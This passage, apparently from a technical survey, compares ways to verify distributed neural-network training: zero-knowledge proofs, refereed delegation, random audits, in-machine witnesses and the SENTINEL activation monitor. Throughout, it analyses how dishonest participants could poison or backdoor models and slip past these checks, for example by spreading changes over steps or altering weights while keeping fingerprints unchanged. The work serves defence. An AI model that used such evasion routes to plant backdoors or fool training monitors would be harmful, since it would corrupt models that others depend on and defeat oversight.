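2. The label holder checks these proofs and rejects the round if one fails. Otherwise it completes the forward and backward passes and updates its weights.
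3. It sends out the gradient for each data holder, a commitment to its new weights, and a proof of its own work.
4. Each data holder checks that proof, updates its weights, commits to the new ones and proves the update.

In the published protocol, the embeddings and gradients are part of the public statements, so an outside auditor would have to see them to check the proofs. Embeddings and gradients can reveal private data.

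### Parallel proofs for the layers

A party must compute its layers one after another because each needs the previous layer's output. It then knows every layer's input and output, so it can prove all the layers at the same time. ZKSL proves the layers in separate threads, links them through their commitments and merges the proofs into one.

This doesn't reduce the total work, so it helps only if the machine has spare capacity. On one 32-core processor, it cut the proving time for LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, from 25.3 to 11.9 seconds. For VGG11, a deeper image network, the time fell only from 247 to 214 seconds. Zheng and colleagues attribute the smaller gains in deeper networks to the limited capacity of a single machine.

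Parallel proving slowed the data holder's forward proof when AlexNet, another image network, was split between two parties. The proof took 26.7 seconds with layers proved in parallel and 23.2 seconds without. Parallel proving still cut the data holder's backward proof from 116 to 46 seconds. The parallel forward proofs may have competed for cores and memory, but the paper doesn't explain the slowdown.

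### Commitments inside the PLONK table

PLONK represents a computation as a table in which each row is an addition or a multiplication. Ana's 3 × 2 = 6 would be one row containing 3, 2, 6 and a marker for multiplication. If a later row also uses the 6, a copy constraint forces the two entries to be equal.

The proof also has to show that the 3 and the 2 are the values Ana publicly committed to. She could add the hash computation to the table and prove that hashing her weight gives the published value, but hash functions take many operations, and a party would have to repeat them for all its weights in every round. Even Poseidon, which was designed for such proofs, needs many extra rows.

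ZKSL instead adds a column (several in the implementation) that holds the private values, and copy constraints tie every use of a weight to its entry there. PLONK already commits to the columns of its table, so the commitment to this column can also serve as the commitment to the weights. The table then doesn't need to contain any hashing.

Zheng and colleagues do not measure how much time this saves because they consider hashing inside the table "essentially infeasible at our scale."

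### A random test for embeddings

Loan records contain categories, such as type of employment. An embedding layer stores a row of weights for each category and looks up the row it needs. Some proof systems turn this lookup into a matrix multiplication, which multiplies the right row by 1 and all the others by 0. With 20,000 rows of nine numbers, that takes 180,000 multiplications per example, nearly all of them by zero.

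ZKSL uses a random vector to compress each row into one number. If the first two rows are (4, 1) and (3, 5) and the random vector is (2, 7), the compressed values are 15 and 41. A party that looks up row 2 but claims it contains (3, 6) gets the pair (2, 48), which is not in the compressed table. As in the other random tests, the party must commit to its rows before it learns the random vector.

The party compresses the table once for the whole batch, and each example then needs only a lookup. This cut the proving time from 4.5 to 2.5 seconds for a batch of 4, and from 38.9 to 2.6 seconds for a batch of 64. In training, the party must compress the table again each round because the weights have changed.

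### Proving in the background

If each party finishes its proof before sending its result, the others spend most of the round waiting. In ZKSL, a party can send its result and commitments immediately and generate the proof in the background. The computation can run at most K rounds ahead of the proofs. If a proof fails, the parties return to the weights from up to K rounds earlier and repeat the work.

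Zheng and colleagues timed split training of LeNet on a machine with graphics processors. A round took 2.751 seconds when the parties waited for each proof, 1.391 seconds with K = 1 and 1.271 seconds with K = 2.

The separate measurements suggest that the saving comes from both parties proving at once. The data holder's proofs take 0.96 seconds and the label holder's take 1.48. When the parties take turns, these times add up, and with computation and data transfer the round takes 2.85 seconds. When both prove at once, the round takes about as long as the slower party's proofs. A larger window cannot do much better, because if each round takes longer to prove than to compute, unfinished proofs pile up until the window is full and the computation has to wait again. After that, only faster or additional provers help.

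Taken literally, the published pseudocode does not allow even this much running ahead, because each round must wait for the previous round's proofs whatever the value of K. The parties' work can therefore overlap only within a round. The program used for the timings may differ from the pseudocode.

The window also lets a dishonest party send false embeddings for up to K rounds and receive gradients in return. Rolling back restores everyone's weights, but the dishonest party still knows the gradients.

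*ZK-HybridFL* (2026) describes background proving for federated learning, where nodes exchange updates to a shared model. Nodes have a grace period of two epochs before a failed proof has consequences. A grace period that long in ZKSL would allow longer delays, but one failed proof would waste much more work.

### The security theorem and its assumptions

The security theorem for ZKSL allows an attacker to take over any parties it likes, even in the middle of training, and to send whatever it wants in their name. The attacker wins in any of three cases:

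- The protocol accepts an embedding or gradient that no correct computation on the committed data could have produced.
- The protocol accepts an update that does not follow from the declared loss.
- An auditor later accepts a record that contains either error.

For n parties and T rounds, in which each party produces at most Q proofs and openings per round, the theorem states:

P(attacker wins) ≤ nTQ(ε_PLONK + ε_com) + δ

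ε_PLONK is the highest probability with which an efficient attacker can prove a false statement in PLONK, and ε_com the highest probability of opening a commitment to two different values. δ is a negligible error from simulating honest parties in the proof.

The argument is that a successful attack on ZKSL would yield an attack on one of its components. Someone trying to break PLONK or the commitments runs the ZKSL attacker and guesses in advance which of the nTQ proofs or openings will be false. The guess is right with probability 1/(nTQ). At the false proof or opening, either a false statement has passed verification or a commitment has two openings. If both are practically impossible, so is the attack on ZKSL.

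The theorem assumes that the setup was honest and that the parties' data were genuine when they committed to them. It also models a simpler protocol than the one in the timing tests. In the simpler protocol, verification follows every round, and a rejected round leaves the model unchanged. With background proving, honest parties act on unverified values. If they roll back correctly after a failure, the weights that finally pass should still be correct, but the theorem does not show this.

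The theorem also assumes only that PLONK has ordinary soundness, but proofs about committed values need knowledge soundness. PLONK has knowledge soundness in a standard idealised model, so the theorem can probably be repaired.

### How ZKSL compares with Kaizen and zkDL

Zheng and colleagues first ran ZKSL on a single machine and compared it with Kaizen, the recursive system of Abbaszadeh and colleagues. The table shows the proving time per training step. Zheng and colleagues do not give the batch size for the two larger networks.

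| Network | Batch | Kaizen | ZKSL | ZKSL, parallel layers | Saving over Kaizen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 2 | 123.9 s | 25.32 s | 11.89 s | 90% |
| LeNet | 4 | 147.8 s | 43.6 s | 25.34 s | 83% |
| LeNet | 8 | 183.7 s | 103.1 s | 49.06 s | 73% |
| AlexNet | not given | 213.2 s | 131.6 s | 98.13 s | 54% |
| VGG11 | not given | 386.5 s | 246.9 s | 213.7 s | 45% |

The savings of "up to 73%" claimed in the abstract are for LeNet with a batch of 8, and savings were larger for smaller batches. Between batches of 2 and 8, Kaizen's time grew by half while ZKSL's time with parallel layers quadrupled, so the advantage would probably shrink further at the larger batch sizes common in training.

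Kaizen also proves more, because its latest proof covers the whole training run. It does this through recursion, which probably explains much of its high proving overhead for small batches. A ZKSL proof covers only recent rounds, so someone who joins late has to check all the earlier proofs too.

The networks are also smaller than their names suggest. This LeNet has about 61,000 weights, and this VGG11 has 1.4 million, compared with 10 million in Kaizen's own test. It is unclear whether Kaizen's times come from its original code and whether they were measured on the same machine.

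The paper calls sumcheck-based systems like Kaizen unsuitable for federated learning because of their larger proofs and "inherent interactivity". Proof size is the stronger objection, since the Fiat–Shamir method removes the interaction.

Proving also seems faster with sumcheck. With graphics processors and parallel layers, ZKSL's two parties take a total of 10.9 seconds to prove one round of VGG11. The sumcheck-based zkDL took 6.2 seconds to prove one step of a network with 10 million weights and a batch of 64. If ZKSL used a batch of 2, as its LeNet times suggest, zkDL proved roughly ten times as many multiplications in a little over half the time. The comparison is rough because the hardware and networks differ.

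In ZKSL, each party checks the other's proofs in 5 to 7 milliseconds, while zkDL's verifier took 6.3 seconds for that step. Fast verification matters when several parties have to check one another in every round.

### Proving time compared with computing time

In the split tests, two parties shared each image network. The next table compares the data holder's proving time with its computing time. The first proving column gives times for a processor without running layers in parallel.

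| Network | Computing | Proving, processor | Proving, processor and parallel layers | Proving, graphics and parallel layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.016 s | 16.9 s (1,054 times) | 6.6 s (411 times) | 0.96 s (60 times) |
| AlexNet | 0.161 s | 139.5 s (867 times) | 73.1 s (454 times) | 8.6 s (53 times) |
| VGG11 | 0.225 s | 128.2 s (570 times) | 63.6 s (283 times) | 7.1 s (31 times) |

These ratios depend heavily on how Zheng and colleagues measured the computing time, which they don't explain. They give only one computing time for each network, although they ran the tests with and without graphics processors on different machines. At least some of the ratios therefore compare a proof on one machine with a computation on another.

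The computing times are also suspiciously long. The data holder's part of VGG11 takes 57 million operations per image in the forward pass and usually about twice as many in the backward pass, so a batch of 2 takes about 340 million. Completing them in 0.225 seconds requires only 1.5 billion operations per second, but a modern 32-core processor can do more than a trillion. The times may come from ZKSL's own integer code, which would be much slower than ordinary training software.

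A graphics processor could plausibly do the same training computation in a millisecond, because the network is so small. Proving would then take about 7,000 times as long as training, instead of 31 times. The low ratios in the table therefore don't measure the overhead of adding proofs to ordinary training.

On a slow network, this overhead would lengthen each round by a smaller factor. Sending data took 0.37 seconds per LeNet round, over ten times as long as both parties' computing. Computing and sending together took 0.41 seconds, so a 1.391-second round with proving is only 3.4 times as long. The extra proving still uses hardware and electricity.

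Even LeNet would be slow to train this way. With batches of 2, one pass through the 60,000 training images takes 30,000 rounds, or 11.6 hours at 1.391 seconds per round. The parties' computing takes about 17 minutes of that.

The fourth test used DeepFM, a loan model with three data holders, one label holder and about 0.4 million weights. On graphics processors, proving took each data holder less than a second per round and the label holder about 1.6 seconds. The model reached 99.39% accuracy, compared with 98.89% for a version trained in PyTorch, a standard training framework. The PyTorch version had higher recall (100% compared with 98.2%) but lower precision (95.7% compared with 99.4%). The proofs' integer arithmetic did no obvious harm, but the difference in accuracy is too small to show that it helped.

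### A proof that leaves out the layers

Alaa and colleagues tested zk-SNARKs with a larger network, ResNet-18, on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The clients held the first layers and a server the rest. However, the circuit they describe does not compute any of these layers. It proves this equation:

W′ = W + K · U

W and W′ are the old and new values of the model, U contains the participants' own models, and K gives each participant's weight in the combination. At the cut between client and server, the circuit covers only one participant, so K is a single number. W, W′ and K are public, and U is private.

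Suppose Ana's old weight is 3 and K is −0.1. If she sets U to 2, she can prove that her new weight is 2.8. If she wants 2.9 instead, she can set U to 1 and prove that. As long as K is not zero, she can find a U for any new weight, within limits on the size of the numbers. The circuit does not tie U to her input, the loss or the gradient she received. Of the four relations each layer needs, the circuit resembles only the weight update, and it lets the prover choose the gradient.

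The proof does not protect U either, because anyone who knows the public values can compute U as (W′ − W)/K, apart from rounding. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge a possible privacy problem and have the participants encrypt their messages. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the values, but a recipient who needs them to check the proof can still read them.

The circuits contain 500, 700 or 1,000 variables. Even the first few layers of ResNet-18 can have more than 9,000 weights, so circuits this small could not cover them, let alone the millions of weights on the server.

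The system also relies on two trusted parties. One receives the participants' private values and makes the proofs, and the other checks the proofs when participants ask. But if everyone trusts the first party with the values, it could check the computation and sign the result instead of making a proof. Alaa and colleagues point out that participants with enough computing power could make their own proofs. Even then, the initial setup would need a trusted party, and the circuit would accept any update.

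The paper nevertheless claims that "each forward and backward calculation is guaranteed to be honest." The circuit does not support this claim; it would have to include the layers' computations and link their values with commitments, as ZKSL does.

The measurements therefore give little information about how much computation per-layer proofs require. They show that the time per batch rises with the number of clients and the size of the circuit. The clients were threads on shared hardware, and tests with more than 15 clients ran on a supercomputer instead of a workstation, so Alaa and colleagues advise looking only at relative times.

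### Proving that a client ran a defence

Even a complete set of per-layer proofs would not stop a client from training on poisoned data. *ZORRO* (Sheybani, Rieger and colleagues, 2025) leaves the training unproved and instead requires each client to prove that it has checked the resulting model for signs of a backdoor.

In this version of split learning, each client holds the first and last layers during its turn, and a server holds the middle ones. Each client receives the client layers from three earlier models, continues training from the one marked as safest, and adds its own result. It then gives each of the four models a risk score, drops the one with the highest, and marks the one with the lowest as the next client's starting point.

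To compute the score, the client arranges the weight changes from its training in a square table. It then applies the discrete cosine transform, which separates gradual variations across the table from rapid ones, and adds up the sizes of the gradual variations. A backdoor has to override behaviour that the model has already learned, and Sheybani and colleagues expect this to produce large gradual variations.

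To keep training moving, the client divides the oldest model's score by 0.7 and multiplies the score of its own model, the newest, by 0.7. Suppose the earlier models score 10, 9 and 12, from oldest to newest, and the client's own scores 11. The adjusted scores are 14.3, 9, 12 and 7.7, so the client drops the oldest model, which has the highest score, and the next client starts from the newest, which has the lowest. If the client's own model had scored 40, its adjusted score would be 28, so the client would drop it and the next client would start from the model that scored 9.

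A client could lie about the scores, so it has to prove they are correct. The proof shows that the models match published hashes, that the scores were computed correctly from those models, and that the client picked the right models to drop and to mark. ZORRO uses Freivalds' test to avoid computing the cosine transform inside the proof. If M is the table and C is the fixed matrix of the transform, the result should be D = CMCᵀ. The proof only checks whether Dr = C(M(Cᵀr)) for a random vector r, which was about 100 times faster than computing the full transform.

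The client proves its computation to the server and the next client at the same time. If one of these two verifiers is dishonest, the other can still reject a false proof. Sheybani and colleagues assume that the server does not collude with dishonest clients. Because the proofs are interactive, someone who joins later cannot check the old ones.

A valid proof doesn't show how the client produced its new model. The client could have used invented records, ignored the training rule or set the weights directly. Security then depends on whether the damage shows up in the score, which has to be tested by experiment because cryptography can't establish it.

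The defence worked in most tests. When two of the ten clients were dishonest, a backdoored CIFAR-10 model assigned 93% of the images with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class. With ZORRO, that share fell to 4.5%, close to the 3.7% in a model trained without an attack. Accuracy on ordinary images was 73.0%, compared with 74.6% without an attack.

The attack success rate on MNIST averaged 37%, although the abstract reports less than 6% overall. Only one of the three runs had a high rate, and the client checks had removed every poisoned model. Sheybani and colleagues then trained three models without poisoned data. Each model assigned all images with the trigger to a single class, which differed between models. The trigger was a white rectangle in a corner that is always black in MNIST, so training had not taught the models how to classify it. In the run with the high rate, the class assigned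 to these images probably matched the attacker's target by chance.

The defence is sensitive to its settings. When clients kept one earlier model instead of three, the attack succeeded on 35% of CIFAR-10 images with the trigger. Lowering the factor from 0.7 to 0.5 had almost the same effect. Without the factor, the attack never succeeded, but accuracy on ordinary images fell to 24% because clients kept returning to old models.

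The proof added less than 10 seconds for up to a million weights on the client's side. Communication stayed under 200 MB and memory use under 1 GB in the networks tested. However, Sheybani and colleagues timed the proofs on a server, not on the small devices they designed the system for.

ZORRO requires less computation than per-layer proofs mainly because it proves much less. A client makes one proof per turn instead of one per training step, and the proof covers only the layers it holds. In ResNet-18, those layers contain 14,666 of the 11.2 million weights. Every client's proof would still be valid even if the server returned false gradients for the whole turn.

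The participants could combine the two kinds of proof by making the risk check part of the declared training rule and proving it along with the layers. This would give them some protection against poisoned data as well as incorrect computation, but they would still have to compute a proof for every training step.

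## Cheaper checks: cost and detection compared

Several alternatives to per-layer proofs require far less computation. They include testing the finished model, repeating some or all of the training, and monitoring the messages between stages for anything unusual. Each misses something or requires trust that a proof would not.

### A cost model

Suppose participants train a model with 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens. The numbers here are illustrative. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ in total. Testing the model needs only the forward pass, which takes two operations per weight per token, so a test on 10 million tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁶ operations. If proving every step takes 50 times as much computation as training, it takes 6 × 10²¹ operations, or 300,000 times as many as the test.

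One GPU performing 10¹⁴ operations per second (about a third of an A100's 16-bit peak) would take 200 seconds to run the test, two weeks to train the model and almost two years to generate the proofs.

The size of the model cancels out of the comparison. If proving costs c times as much as training, T is the number of training tokens and E the number of test tokens, then

proving / testing = 6cT / 2E = 3cT / E.

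The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Proving cost divided by testing cost |
|---|---|
| As above | 300,000 |
| Proving costs 400 times as much as training | 2.4 million |
| Proving costs 10,000 times as much as training | 60 million |
| The test uses 100 million tokens | 30,000 |
| 100 tests during training | 3,000 |
| 1,000 tests during training | 300 |
| A test after each of 20,000 steps | 15 |

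The factor of 50 is within the range that Zheng and colleagues measured, but they compared proving with an unusually slow computation. A factor of 400 matches the earlier rough estimate for zkDL. The highest factor comes from *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), which says that proving takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. As one example, *Verde* wrongly gives 15 minutes as the time to prove a training step for a network with 125 million weights. Abbaszadeh and colleagues measured that time on a network with 10 million.

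Testing after every step would take over three times as much compute as the training, and it still wouldn't find a backdoor that has no effect on the test. With that much compute available, it would be better to repeat the training and compare the results, which takes a fiftieth of the compute assumed for proving.

### Repeating a neighbour's work

In Lu and colleagues' scheme, each stage repeats its predecessor's computation on the input the predecessor claims to have used. A dishonest predecessor could invent an input and send the matching output, so each stage also sends its output directly to the stage two places ahead, which can then check the claimed input.

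The participants compute almost every layer twice, and each processor has to store the weights of two stages. Dolatabadi and colleagues give a throughput of 6,483 tokens per second with duplicated work and 12,966 without. The first number is exactly half the second, so they probably calculated it rather than measured it.

Recomputation detects small changes as well as large ones, but if two neighbouring stages collude, the one that should report a change can leave it unreported. Lu and colleagues tested the scheme only against reversed activations, which are easy to detect.

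### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Arun and colleagues use refereed delegation. A client gives the same training job to two or more providers and accepts the result if they all agree. If they disagree, a referee finds out who is wrong. The client can be the referee, even if it has too little computing power to train the model.

If two providers start from the same weights and end with different ones, there must be a first step at which they diverge. Each provider saves its weights and optimiser state at regular intervals and sends the referee a hash of each saved state. Suppose training takes 8,000 steps and the providers first diverge at step 3,217:

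1. The providers send hashes for every 400th step. The hashes match at step 3,200 and differ at step 3,600.
2. They repeat those 400 steps and send hashes for every 20th. The hashes match at 3,200 and differ at 3,220.
3. They repeat those 20 steps and send a hash for each. The hashes match after step 3,216 and differ after step 3,217.

The referee now has to settle one training step, but even one step may need more memory than the referee has. The providers therefore repeat the step and hash the inputs and outputs of every operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a weight update. They combine these hashes in pairs until one remains, forming a Merkle tree. Each provider's final hash must match the one it sent earlier for the step, so it cannot change its account of what it did.

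The referee then looks for the first operation where the two lists differ. If the providers disagree about which operation comes next, the referee checks the model's description. If they disagree about an input, it checks which version appears in the starting weights or in the output of an earlier operation. The referee needs to run the operation itself only if the providers agree on the inputs but not on the output.

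In the two-weight model, suppose one provider is honest and a second changes Ana's new weight from 2.8 to 2.9. Both report the same activations and gradients, so their lists first differ at the weight update, 3 − 0.1 × 2, where 0.1 is the learning rate. The referee computes only this expression, gets 2.8 and rejects the second provider's result.

Arun and colleagues estimate that checking one operation in a large language model takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The referee can also split a large matrix multiplication into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory.

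Settling a dispute also takes the providers little computation. In the example, each repeats 421 of the 8,000 steps, or 5.3%. Saving 100 states per round instead of 20 reduces the share to about 1% but requires more storage. One copy of the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 32 GB at 32-bit precision, so 20 copies take 640 GB and 100 take 3.2 TB. Also saving the state of an optimiser such as AdamW would triple these figures.

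The referee always accepts the correct result if at least one provider is honest. If all are dishonest, it may accept a false result, and if they all submit the same false result, there is no dispute for the referee to resolve. Arun and colleagues therefore stress that providers should be unlikely to collude or to depend on the same data centre.

In Verde, each provider trains the whole model on one graphics processor, and the paper leaves models split across several processors to future work. A second worker in a pipeline could repeat a stage's computation on the same batch, but in the loan example from the first section, this would require giving a second party the bank's private records. Verde's referee also has access to the training data and starting weights, so the method suits participants who contribute computing power better than those who contribute private information.

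### Making honest results match

Two honest providers can get different results because the order of additions affects the rounding. A computer that keeps three digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Graphics processors add numbers in different orders, so simply comparing hashes would start disputes between honest parties.

Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that fixes the order of the additions. When they trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights at 32-bit precision, RepOps added 67% to the training time on an A100 and 374% on a smaller processor, the T4. Two providers using RepOps would therefore need 3.3 to 9.5 times as much computing time as one ordinary 32-bit run. Large models are usually trained with 16-bit numbers, for which an A100's peak speed is up to 16 times as high, so the overhead compared with usual training could be much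 larger.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) take a different approach in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. "Optimistic" means that a result stands unless someone challenges it. According to Arun and colleagues, the trainer computes at a higher precision than it needs, rounds the results and records the rounding decisions that could differ between machines. For example, if the trainer gets 0.2499 and another machine gets 0.2501, rounding to one decimal gives 0.2 and 0.3. The second machine uses the trainer's record to round down as well.

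This adds 20 to 40% to GPT-2's training time, less than RepOps adds to the Llama model's. It also produces 18 MB of rounding data per step, or 360 GB for 20,000 steps. Arun and colleagues object that the method works only if the differences between machines stay within the extra digits, and that nothing guarantees this.

### Random audits

An auditor doesn't have to check every step. If a participant breaks the rule in m steps, and the auditor checks each step independently with probability p, then

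P(caught) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

If a participant submits 10 false steps and the auditor has a 10% chance of checking each one, the auditor catches the participant with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. To raise this to 99%, the auditor must check about 37% of all steps. This share depends heavily on the number of false steps.

| False steps | Caught if the auditor checks 1% of steps | Caught if it checks 10% | Share to check for a 99% chance |
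|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 99% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 37% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.5% |

An audit therefore works well against a participant who saves effort by skipping thousands of computations, but poorly against one who needs to cheat only once. When Ana changes her new weight to 2.9 and follows the rule afterwards, only one step in the run is false, and an auditor who checks 10% of the steps would miss it nine times out of ten.

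The backdoor of Ersoy and colleagues is easier to catch with random audits because the dishonest stage added its change gradually, and every addition broke the update relation. Adding the whole change at once would probably escape a 10% audit, but it caused a spike in validation loss. Watching the loss and auditing random steps therefore complement each other. An attacker could still try to spread the change over just enough steps to avoid the spike, but nobody has measured how many steps that would take.

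The participant must not know which steps the auditor will check until it has committed to all of them. For every step, it commits to these values:

- The weights and optimiser state before and after the step.
- The activation and gradient it received, and those it sent.
- The training examples or labels, if it holds any.
- The seed for any random choices, such as dropout.

As with proofs, the weights after one step must match the weights before the next. The participant must also keep the values themselves until the auditor has chosen which steps to check. Otherwise, it could discard them and claim a technical fault whenever the auditor picked a false step.

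The participant must not be able to control or rerun the selection of steps to audit. A participant with 10 false steps escapes a 10% audit 35% of the time. If it could rerun the selection by changing a random number in its commitments, it would need about three attempts on average to find one that misses every false step.

Hashes are sufficient as commitments when the auditor repeats the chosen steps itself. Arun and colleagues hashed the weights and optimiser state of a model with 1 billion weights in about 2.5 seconds on an ordinary processor. Doing this for 20,000 steps would take about 14 hours, compared with two weeks of training in the cost model. However, the auditor sees the participant's private weights and data for the chosen steps.

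The participant could instead prove the chosen steps, which would keep them private. If proving a step takes 50 times as much compute as training it, proving 4.5% of the steps would take about 2.3 times as much compute as the whole training run. But proofs need a different kind of commitment. At the speed Liang and colleagues measured, committing to 1 billion weights takes over two minutes, so 20,000 commitments would take about a month on one processor. Hashing the weights first and making the slower commitment only for the chosen steps would not solve the problem, because the participant would have to prove that the hash and the commitment were made from the same weights, and computing a hash inside a proof takes a lot of compute.

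*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates that checking a finished language model's answer costs about 1% as much as producing it. The model generates its answer one token at a time, but a checker who already has the answer can process all the tokens at once. A training step already processes its tokens at once, so repeating it to check it costs as much as running it the first time.

Another objection to random checks, from Dolatabadi and colleagues, is that some attacks ruin training within a few steps. The audit would find the culprit eventually, but the participants would have to go back to earlier weights and repeat the work.

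### An audit inside the trainer's machine

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines random audits with an easily computed fingerprint of the weights. The trainer runs a second program alongside its own that signs a record of every training step. The record includes a hash of the data and fingerprints of the weights and optimiser state before and after the step. After signing the record, the program uses it to generate a random number that decides whether to repeat the step. In the experiments, the program repeated 1% of steps. A secret key that changes after each use keeps the trainer from trying out different records.

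The fingerprint of the weights has to be fast to compute because the program uses it at every step. The program multiplies each row of a weight matrix by a few fixed vectors. For a row of three weights and the single vector (1, 2, −1), changing one weight always changes the result, so the trainer can hide a change only by altering at least two weights, for example by adding 1 to both the first and the third. With l vectors in general position, the trainer has to alter at least l + 1 weights in a row.

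For a model with 2 billion weights on two H100 GPUs, the method increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Liu and Sharma got their best results when they divided the model between GPUs, because the program could copy data while the GPUs waited for each other.

They also added, removed or replaced training text. With 1% of steps repeated, the program almost always detected changes to as much text as earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. But they spread these changes evenly over the run, and checking 1% of steps would miss a single false step 99% of the time, as the table above shows. Liu and Sharma argue that a cheater would need about 100 complete training runs to get past the checks, but this can't be true for someone who cheats in only one step.

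The proven guarantee is also weaker than the experiments suggest. When the program repeats a step, it compares the full optimiser state, but for the weights it compares only the fingerprint and one randomly chosen weight. If a trainer alters 21 of a billion weights without changing the fingerprint, and the program repeats that step, the chance that it picks an altered weight is about 2 in 100 million. In practice, such changes may be hard to use. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a model with 100 million weights while keeping its fingerprint the same, and checking the fingerprint still detected every altered model they report.

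The check depends on the second program, which runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer cannot copy its secrets or change how it works. In their proofs, they also assume a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly, but they did not use one in the timing tests. Per-layer proofs don't rely on hiding code from the prover.

The experiments involved only one trainer, who controlled both processors. In a split model, each participant would need to run the program and treat the activations and gradients it receives as part of its data. Neighbours could then compare hashes of what they sent and received. This seems feasible, but nobody has tested it.

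### Watching for unusual activations

SENTINEL, the system of Dolatabadi and colleagues, doesn't repeat any computation. Trusted verifier nodes stand between the stages and pass on every activation and gradient. Several workers run each stage, and the verifier keeps a moving average m of their activations:

new m = 0.9 × old m + 0.1 × average of the workers' latest activations.

For gradients, it uses 0.8 and 0.2. It then measures how far each worker's message is from the moving average in four ways, including the average difference between entries and the share of entries whose sign differs.

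The verifier uses recent honest messages to estimate how much deviation is normal. Suppose the middle half of these deviations lies between 4 and 6, with a median of 5. A common rule allows 1.5 times the width of that range on either side of the median, so the verifier would flag a deviation of 8 or more. SENTINEL adjusts the factor of 1.5 during training to keep false alarms rare.

A worker is usually banned after five violations, or immediately if a deviation is more than 100 times the limit. The verifier replaces suspicious gradients with the moving average so that training can continue. It also warns the verifiers further along, so that they don't blame honest workers for passing on the damage.

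In the standard experiment with 128 workers, each of the 16 stages had eight workers, two of them malicious. The table shows the results for several attacks. F1 combines precision, the share of banned workers who were malicious, with recall, the share of malicious workers who were banned.

| Attack | F1 | Final loss without SENTINEL | Final loss with SENTINEL | Loss of honest training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
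| Activations replaced with zeros | 100% | 11.76 | 3.81 | 3.82 |
| Noise added to activations | 88% | 3.89 | 3.83 | 3.82 |
| Gradients 100 steps old | 100% | 10.16 | 3.83 | 3.82 |
| All gradient signs reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.82 |
| 1% of gradient signs reversed | 0% | 3.98 | 3.99 | 3.82 |

F1 scores were above 90% for only 16 of the 24 attacks in Dolatabadi and colleagues' main table, although they claim scores consistently above that level. When three of eight workers at each stage used a mixture of attacks, the scores were 87 to 90%. For the largest model, with 4 billion weights and 176 workers, F1 was 80%, and nearly a third of the malicious workers went undetected. The model's final loss was still only slightly higher than with honest training (3.71 compared with 3.67).

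SENTINEL adds little computation. For a 4-billion-parameter model, Dolatabadi and colleagues put the price of a verifier node at $0.154 per hour, compared with $1.212 for a worker. One of their tests used 32 verifier nodes for 128 workers, which would add about 3% to the hourly cost at these prices. SWARM already uses such nodes to pass messages between stages, so the actual increase may be smaller.

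SENTINEL's main drawback is that it requires trust. The organisers have to run the verifier nodes, which have access to every activation and gradient. They also need honest workers for the first 1,000 of the 5,000 steps, so that the verifiers have a baseline for what is normal. When verification started earlier, SENTINEL banned many honest workers.

Honest workers must also be the majority at every stage. The experiments ensured this by placing equal numbers of malicious workers at each stage. If the 32 malicious workers were instead assigned at random to the 128 places, they would have more than an 80% chance of making up at least half the workers at one or more stages. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that random placement is safe with enough workers. For 16 stages and 99% confidence, their formula requires about 59 workers per stage if a quarter of all workers are malicious.

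### Weak attacks and backdoors

Dolatabadi and colleagues acknowledge that weak attacks can go undetected, but argue that these do little harm to convergence. In a comparison of more than 75 attacks, the ones that increased the loss most were usually the ones SENTINEL detected. They also prove that, under simplified conditions, undetected malicious workers can move the result only a limited distance from where honest training would converge, and that this distance shrinks as the detection limit is lowered.

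The missed attacks did noticeable harm. Reversing 1% of the gradient signs raised the loss from 3.82 to 3.99, or perplexity from about 46 to 54. The model still kept learning, whereas the attacks that SENTINEL stopped would have ruined it.

The reply does not work for backdoors because it relies on the loss as the measure of harm. The backdoor of Ersoy and colleagues left the validation loss almost unchanged, so it was harmless by the standard of convergence. The theorem does not rule out backdoors either, since a model can be close to a good solution for ordinary text and still contain one.

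SENTINEL might also miss such an attack, because the dishonest stage computed its activations correctly from slowly changing weights, and a moving average follows slow changes. In SENTINEL's setting, other workers hold the same weights, so a worker who altered only its own copy might stand out. A more careful attacker could try to add the change to everyone's weights when the workers combine their weight gradients. SENTINEL does not check this exchange and relies on other defences to protect it.

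Dolatabadi and colleagues tested an attacker who knew how SENTINEL works and slowly pushed its messages in a chosen direction. SENTINEL caught every such worker, but the attack was meant to disrupt training, and it doubled the loss when there was no verification. They list backdoors as a separate threat that their method does not address.

### The checks side by side

The table orders the checks by their approximate overhead, measured relative to ordinary training, so an overhead of 1 means repeating the whole run. The figures for the test, the audit and the proofs come from the cost model, and the others come from experiments of very different sizes.

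| Check | Extra cost | What it catches | Who must be trusted | What others see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test of the finished model | 0.0002 | Faults that lower the score, but not who caused them | Whoever runs the test | The model's outputs |
| SENTINEL (Dolatabadi and colleagues) | About 0.03 | Unusual activations and gradients, but not all weak attacks; untested on backdoors | Verifier nodes, the first and last stages, all workers at the start and most workers later | Verifiers see all activations and gradients |
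| Repeating a random 10% of steps | 0.1, plus hashing | 65% of participants with 10 false steps, 10% of those with one | The auditor and the source of random numbers | The auditor sees weights and data for the chosen steps |
| Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | Up to 0.19 | Changes spread over many steps; untested on split models | The program on the trainer's machine | Hashes, fingerprints and a few weights, plus the starting and final weights |
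| Duplicated stages (Lu and colleagues) | About 1 | Any false computation, unless neighbours collude | The first and last stages and, for tracing faults, a central server | Each stage's weights are known to the next |
| Repetition with recorded rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | 1.4–1.8 | Any false step, if machines differ only in the extra digits | At least one of the parties that do the computation | Both parties see all weights and data |
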